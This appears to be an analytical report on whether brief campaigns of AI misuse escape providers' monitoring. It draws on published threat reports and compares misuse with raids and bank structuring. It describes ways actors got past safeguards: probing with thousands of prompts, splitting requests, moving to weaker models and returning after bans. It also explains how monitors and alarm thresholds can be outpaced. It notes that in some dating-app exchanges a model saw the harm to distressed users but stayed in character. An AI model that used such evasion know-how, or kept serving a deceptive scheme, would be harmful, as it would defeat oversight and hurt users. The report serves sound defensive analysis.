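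One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different method of getting the model to reveal its reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the company then used the few methods that had worked in a larger campaign. This is the clearest published example of probing in the sense used here, since the company learned from what the safeguards let through. The testing was not low-intensity, though, and so many failed requests give a provider plenty to notice.

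Google has reported similar attempts against its Gemini models. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, the company tracked more than 100,000 prompts meant to expose and copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and its systems countered them automatically. Google therefore recognised many related prompts, but this figure doesn't measure how many others it missed.

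Providers can also find campaigns by searching past activity. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. The investigators already knew which institutions interested them, so a lone user with no known affiliation would be harder to find this way.

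### How actors gave themselves away

Some campaigns made mild requests but revealed their purpose elsewhere. The procurement agent wrote briefings for his director that explicitly described the work as a way around European trade controls. The users of three accounts linked to Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which hide a user's location, but repeatedly told Claude their location, employer and job.

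OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that produced social media posts with invented personas. The operators also used ChatGPT to write and edit their work reports, which revealed how they tried to keep the operation secret.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under the names of invented journalists. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

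Much of the published material came from people rather than ChatGPT. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operation hired researchers in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. A monitor that looked only for propaganda would have missed much of what the accounts were for.

These disclosures help providers, but they make the published cases less representative. An office worker who must report to a superior every week is likely to paste incriminating text into the model eventually, while someone who works alone and asks only the questions he needs has less reason to. Investigators can therefore explain campaigns run by bureaucracies and careless people more easily, and may also find more of them.

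Outside help can also expose campaigns that a provider has missed. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. The operator had been using Claude every day to produce material for a radio station. Because the campaign was long and frequent, low activity can't explain why Anthropic needed the tip. The scripts probably looked like ordinary local journalism, as the operator intended.

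### Fast or hidden, but not low-intensity

Several well-known cases have little bearing on whether brief campaigns escape detection. The thieves who went from a stolen credential to control of a company's cloud systems took roughly three hours, but their AI agents did a great deal in that time. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the 832 banned accounts in their study had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for running coding agents. An operation that uses such agents may last only an afternoon and still leave thousands of requests for a monitor to examine.

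Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) describes attackers increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several AI agents working on their own. If this trend continues, many attackers will spend less time at the keyboard but send more requests. Human investigators would find it harder to stop them in time, but automated monitors would probably notice them more easily.

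Other actors hid their activity in legitimate customers' accounts. The political hacker used stolen API keys for a month and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. SecurityBrief, reporting on Google's September 2026 findings, describes an intruder who entered a company's cloud account, turned on AI services there and tried to obtain more computing power. Neither actor needed short visits to hide, although a short visit from a stolen account might be even harder to spot.

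Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for more than 4,700 invented people on the dating apps, or nearly 170,000 a day. Anthropic says that the instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service, and that neither the deception nor the charges to users were visible within any single exchange. The case shows that a single request may reveal little, but the operation was far too large to count as a low-intensity campaign.

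### Coming back after a ban

Published cases provide stronger evidence about whether banned operators return than about whether brief campaigns escape detection. After Anthropic banned the research platform's accounts in May 2026 and partners helped take down its relay networks, the operator regained access within days. In later exchanges, Anthropic saw that the research had continued and that Claude was helping to edit its results. Monitoring had detected the platform, but the bans did not end the campaign.

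When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the company quickly moved its traffic to another pool it had ready. An actor with such a reserve loses little time after a ban, even if the provider finds every account in the first pool.

Some actors move from one company's models to another's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was linked to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published details. If each company had kept its findings private, the second campaign would have looked like the work of a new actor.

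Better safeguards can also push an actor to other models without a ban. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, but gave up after the safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic then saw Zhipu's employees switch to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' protections to be weaker.

Companies close accounts and also try to stop the people behind them from returning. In August 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of a scam network in the Cambodian city of Poipet and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that OpenAI also banned a group of Russian accounts that month, which had used VPNs to hide their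 origin while promoting a think tank. Such reports rarely include follow-up. If a company doesn't mention a return, the actor may have given up, moved to a competitor or come back undetected.

### What the 832 banned accounts add

Guru and colleagues studied hundreds of accounts, which should be more informative than individual stories, which can mislead. They found that the highest-risk actors were not always the most prolific. The correlation between risk and the number of attack techniques was 0.27, so variation in one accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other (0.27² ≈ 0.07).

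The most dangerous actor in the study, which ran a spying campaign that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025, received the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The type of technique indicated an account's risk better than the number of techniques did. The 54 accounts that used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

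None of this shows that dangerous actors use AI models sparingly. The study counted techniques, and an actor can use one technique in a single request or in ten thousand. The spying campaign used AI agents to carry out many stages of its attacks, so it certainly involved more than a brief exchange of mild questions.

The study also leaves out most of the accounts relevant to this question. Guru and colleagues chose the 832 from a larger number of banned accounts because their records were detailed enough to identify the techniques. Someone who asked five mild questions and never returned would leave little detail, even if Anthropic had banned the account.

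This selection can also distort the correlation. If Anthropic tends to notice accounts that use many techniques or do something very dangerous, accounts with few techniques and low risk would be missing from the sample. Including them would strengthen the link between the two measures, so the correlation among all abusive accounts may be stronger than 0.27.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but they acknowledge better detection may have contributed to the rise.

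### Why the cases cannot give the share missed

The public reads about a campaign only if the provider notices it, gathers enough evidence to understand it, and decides to publish the case. Each step probably favours large campaigns over small ones. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has identified.

Suppose that in one year there are 100 loud campaigns and 1,000 quiet ones. The provider catches 90% of the loud ones and 5% of the quiet ones, or 90 and 50, and misses the other 960, which are 87% of the total. It then publishes half of the loud cases it caught and a tenth of the quiet ones, so its report contains 45 loud cases and 5 quiet ones. A reader might conclude that misuse is usually loud, although more than 90% of the campaigns were quiet.

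Now suppose there were only 50 quiet campaigns and the provider caught all of them. If everything else stays the same, it has missed only 10 of 150 campaigns, or about 7%. But it publishes the same report as before, with 45 loud cases and 5 quiet ones, so readers of the report can't tell the two years apart.

A company's findings also depend on what it searches for. Software for conventional weapons was a new category of misuse in Anthropic's September report. Earlier reports didn't include it, possibly because the company's investigators weren't searching for it, so people may have used Claude for this before.

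Companies also have reasons for choosing the cases they publish. Anthropic uses its biology cases to argue for data retention and trusted-access programmes, and its distillation cases to accuse commercial rivals. The accounts can still be true, and outsiders would know much less without them. But a company has little to gain from writing at length about campaigns it found years late or understood only in part.

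Researchers could roughly estimate the share of campaigns missed if providers published how many were found both by their own systems and through outside tips. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in a second. Suppose a provider's own systems find 40 campaigns in a year and outside tips point to 10, of which the provider already knew 4. Its systems have then found 4 of the 10 campaigns in an independent sample. If they found the same share of all campaigns, there were about 100, and the provider and its outside sources together missed about 54.

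The estimate would probably be lower than the true number, because a quiet campaign is likely to escape both the monitors and outside investigators, but it would still be more informative than a list of successes. Anthropic says that outside tips led to the cases in Kenya and the Central African Republic, but it doesn't say how many other tips it received or how many were about accounts it had already found.

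## Where does the comparison with raids hold, and where does it break?

Published cases cannot show how often quiet misuse of AI models succeeds. The history of raids can help answer that question only where each part of a raid behaves like its counterpart in AI misuse.

| Part of a raid | Counterpart in misuse | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Raider | The person or group behind a campaign | Well |
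| Terrain | The provider's service | Badly, because the provider built it and can change it |
| Concealment | The traffic of ordinary users | Well |
| Defender's mass | Classifiers and investigators | Badly for classifiers, better for investigators |
| Counter-attack | Refusals, warnings and bans | Badly, because a ban removes an account and not a person |
| Withdrawal | Ending a visit | Partly, because the user leaves but the records may stay |
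| Plunder | The model's answers | Partly, because nobody can take an answer back |

### Where the comparison holds

Like raiders, people who misuse a model choose when to act, but timing helps them less. Raiders wait until the garrison is asleep or far away, whereas a classifier works equally well at any hour. Timing matters mainly when the response depends on people, since an investigator may not look at Saturday's alert until Monday.

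Choosing where to strike may be more useful. Raiders look for a weakly defended post, as a misuser might look for a model with weaker safeguards. In May 2026, Anthropic discovered that a researcher outside the US was using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, Claude gave help that Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. Unlike an army, which can't always keep valuable targets away from its weakest posts, a provider can make sure that its least guarded models are also its least useful.

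Ordinary users conceal an abuser much as a population conceals guerrillas, and they provide more cover when more of them are doing something similar. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions AI agents took through the company's public API, while no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Someone who wants malicious code therefore has many more users to hide among than someone who asks about biological viruses. Some legitimate activity also looks like abuse. One of the riskiest groups of actions involved building hidden ways to steal API keys, but Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest actions were tests and not attacks.

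People who misuse a model may do innocent work most of the time. Anthropic identified nine accounts belonging to the Russian group that built drone-swarm software, and the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. An army has the same problem with guerrillas who farm by day.

Villagers usually know who their guerrillas are, and Lawrence's raids depended on people who chose not to give the raiders away. But other users of an AI model don't know that the abuser exists, so they can't protect him or inform on him. The provider has to use statistics to find him among its users, or wait for a tip from someone outside.

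Defenders who cannot tell guerrillas from civilians tend to hurt civilians. AI providers' wrongful refusals and bans are trivial next to the camps of the Boer War, but both burden many people to stop a few. In war, this can strengthen the raiders because bereaved relatives join them. A chemist whose harmless question is refused is unlikely to start misusing AI models, but she may take the question to a service with fewer checks.

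The covert research platform offers some evidence of this. Its developers said their academic customers were sensitive to blocks by Claude's safety classifiers, so the developers sent blocked questions to another company's model. Some of the research was alarming, so these customers don't represent ordinary dissatisfied ones. Still, every honest user who moves to a reseller relay makes the dishonest users there harder to pick out.

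### A defender who is already there

A provider can check each request automatically with a copy of the same classifier. Since it already pays to answer the request, the check need only add a fraction to the cost. Lawrence, by contrast, thought the Turks would need 600,000 men because every few square miles required a separate post. In Deitchman's model, splitting troops among many posts also makes each post easier to destroy, whereas each copy of a classifier works as well as the original.

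The provider does have to gather evidence, much as an army has to concentrate its troops. Signs of misuse on forty unlinked accounts are like troops in forty posts too far apart to help one another, and linking the accounts lets a monitor consider those signs together.

Being present during misuse also achieves nothing if the system doesn't act. In a small number of the dating-app exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including in some where the user had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

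Guerrillas often know the terrain better than the army hunting them, but an AI provider built the system being misused, can change it overnight and keeps most of its alarm thresholds secret. However, it cannot monitor every part of that system equally well. Anthropic can link requests across sessions in Claude Code, its own product, but in February 2026 it had no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions of agent activity. When people reach a model through another company's software, the provider may not even be able to tell where one session ends and the next begins.

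### After the visit

Raiders need time to get away, but someone misusing a model can log off in a second, so the "time to withdraw" in the timing condition is close to zero. However, a provider that retains the text can read exactly what that person asked, whereas a raid leaves behind only damage and witnesses.

Later requests can also change how investigators interpret earlier ones. Anthropic describes an actor in China who used Claude to build about 16 modules of electronic-warfare software, which went through 12 versions. Midway through, the actor changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including major air bases and a command bunker. An investigator who had the earlier versions could reread them with those targets in mind.

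Actors can keep records too. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions so that its AI agents could resume mid-campaign. The group lost little by splitting the work into short sessions, because it never had to start again.

A provider that discovers a weakness in its model can fix it for every user, whereas closing an unguarded gate protects only one fort from raiders. After investigating the weapons cases, for example, Anthropic launched new classifiers for traffic related to high-yield explosives and weapons development.

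Attackers can reuse a discovery just as widely, though. A Russian-speaking criminal actor found one method that worked and tried it, with small changes, on about thirty AI companies in four days. A fix at one company helps the others only if they hear about it. Some misuse also involves no flaw that a provider could fix. Bert, for example, asks only plain vocabulary questions, such as other words for a small boat, and a provider could stop him only by refusing to answer questions like these.

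### Bans and plunder

Banning an account is less final than killing or capturing a guerrilla, which leaves the enemy with one fighter fewer. The person behind a banned account may be able to open another, so a ban makes misuse harder without necessarily stopping it.

Account bans should generally deter large campaigns much better than small ones. Suppose, using invented prices, that a new account costs $5 and lasts for 50 requests before the provider closes it. Someone who needed three million requests to copy a model would have to buy 60,000 accounts for $300,000. Someone who wanted forty answers would need one account for $5. If the provider closed accounts after 25 requests instead, the copier would pay $600,000 and the other person $10.

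Troops who catch up with raiders can sometimes recover prisoners or cattle, but a provider cannot recover an answer. The answer can also spread beyond the person who received it. Anthropic found that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and trained on them. Anthropic adds that its safeguards do not carry over to a model trained on Claude's answers. The contrast is weaker for raids that aim to destroy, such as the one at Lofoten, where the Germans could not recover the fuel that the commandos burned.

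Late detection can still prevent harm if the actor has more to do before anyone gets hurt. A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, and a software flaw becomes much less useful once the maker fixes it, so a warning several days after the misuse may come soon enough. A late warning helps much less with a weapon design or a laboratory technique, which the actor can keep using.

A provider can also make the plunder less valuable in advance. For example, Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, so a rival developer learns less from stolen transcripts.

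### What can someone get from a short visit?

Some harms may take only one good answer from a model. The political hacker with the stolen API keys came close to this. Anthropic reports that the hacker used Claude in a single session to develop and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites. The attack worked on at least four victims' sites. A monitor that raises an alarm only after many requests is of little use against such a session, so the provider has to rely on its live classifiers.

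Other harms require sustained work. A China-based actor used Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo weapon and revised it over many drafts. A single session would not have produced much of this, and each new session gave Anthropic another chance to detect the misuse.

Copying a model takes a large volume of answers, so a single short visit is almost useless for it. But it may take fewer answers than the published campaigns suggest, because Anthropic found in its own research that copying can produce significant gains from fewer exchanges than those campaigns had collected.

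Much of the misuse that Guru and colleagues studied resembles a raid for plunder, because the attacker leaves with a tool that can be used without the model. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used AI to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 used it to move between computers in a victim's network, where an attacker who wants guidance has to keep asking the model. This may be changing. Between the first and second halves of the year studied, tool development fell by 12%, and the use of AI to find user accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%. If attackers keep moving towards live operations, providers will have more activity to examine.

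### How much work fits into one session

METR, a nonprofit, evaluates how difficult a task AI models can finish. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. METR measures this with more than a hundred software tasks.

The horizon is growing quickly. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

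A task that would take a person a week may take a model far less time. In February 2026, Anthropic compared METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours of human work, with how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds, and only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a visit of a few minutes could contain work that would take a person hours. An hour of agent use also wouldn't attract attention by itself, since Anthropic says Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool.

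Models do worse on ordinary work than on these tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with AI companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

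But an attacker may not need work of that standard. A clumsy phishing page can still steal a password, and a method that fails half the time is good enough for someone who can try again. Each attempt does, however, give the monitor another request to score. As with benchmark tasks, the attacker can often check the result of a computer attack at once. Biology and weapons engineering involve slow physical tests, so a brief campaign probably achieves less in those fields.

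The amount of use is a poor guide to uplift, the extra ability to do harm that a model gives. In biology, the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help from thousands of messages to weak models, while a relay customer got a complete grant application from Opus 5 in about an hour. In computer attacks, Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. The Chinese-speaking group included two undergraduates, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month. That suggests considerable uplift, though one of the students had already interned at a security company. These are one company's judgements of individual cases. Nobody compared the actors with similar people working without AI, so it is hard to say how much they would have managed without it.

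### More help per visit, but perhaps more evidence

As models improve, an actor can finish a task in fewer requests, which leaves fewer requests for a monitor to connect. But a request for a larger piece of a harmful task may look more suspicious.

The earlier example of a cumulative monitor shows how these effects can offset each other. Suppose a task takes 400 requests and the classifier flags 5% of them. The alarm sounds after about 194 requests, roughly halfway through. If a better model cuts the task to 100 requests and the flag rate stays the same, the actor will probably finish before the alarm sounds. But if the classifier flags 12% of the larger requests, the alarm sounds after about 50, again roughly halfway. An increase of about 2.4 times in the flag rate is enough to offset a fourfold cut in requests, because the evidence in each request grows faster than the flag rate. If the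 whole task fits into one request, however, the monitor has no other requests to combine it with.

Whether larger requests look worse depends on the harm. Claude's safeguards became less consistent once the Iranian actor split the work into smaller requests, so in that case the larger ones were probably easier to recognise.

When research has both peaceful and harmful uses, even seeing the whole project may not reveal its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research. If they could not tell what their work was for, a classifier may not be able to either. For this kind of work, better models probably help the actor more than the monitor.

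### Are bank deposits a closer parallel?

The best argument for keeping the comparison with raids is that the timing condition still works if it counts requests instead of hours:

requests to finish the task < requests before detection + requests made while the provider decides

This explains how a provider can detect a campaign and still fail to stop it. The provider can improve both the evidence it gets from each request and the speed of its decisions. In Edwards's study of swarming, knowing both sides' positions mattered more than elusiveness, which suggests working on the closest equivalent for a provider, knowing which accounts belong together.

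The best argument against the comparison is that the two kinds of attacker want different things. Raids work mainly because the defender spreads out his troops to prevent the next one. Lawrence even left the railway to Medina partly working so that the Turks would stay there. A person who wants a forbidden answer gains nothing when the provider hires more reviewers, and he needs the service to keep running. Theories about wearing down a stronger enemy are therefore of little use in explaining his behavior, as are Deitchman's equations, in which both sides are trying to destroy each other.

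Structuring, which means splitting cash deposits to avoid a report, is closer to AI misuse than a raid is in this respect. The depositor wants the bank's ordinary service and blends in with shopkeepers who deposit similar amounts. The bank's remedy is to add the deposits together, and an AI provider needs to combine scattered activity in the same way.

But the authorities can still trace or seize the money months later, while a harmful answer may already have done its damage by then. The depositor also doesn't need to probe for the limit, because the $10,000 figure is public. Structuring is therefore the better comparison for judging whether a provider will notice misuse split into small pieces, though raids remain more useful for judging whether it will notice soon enough to prevent harm.
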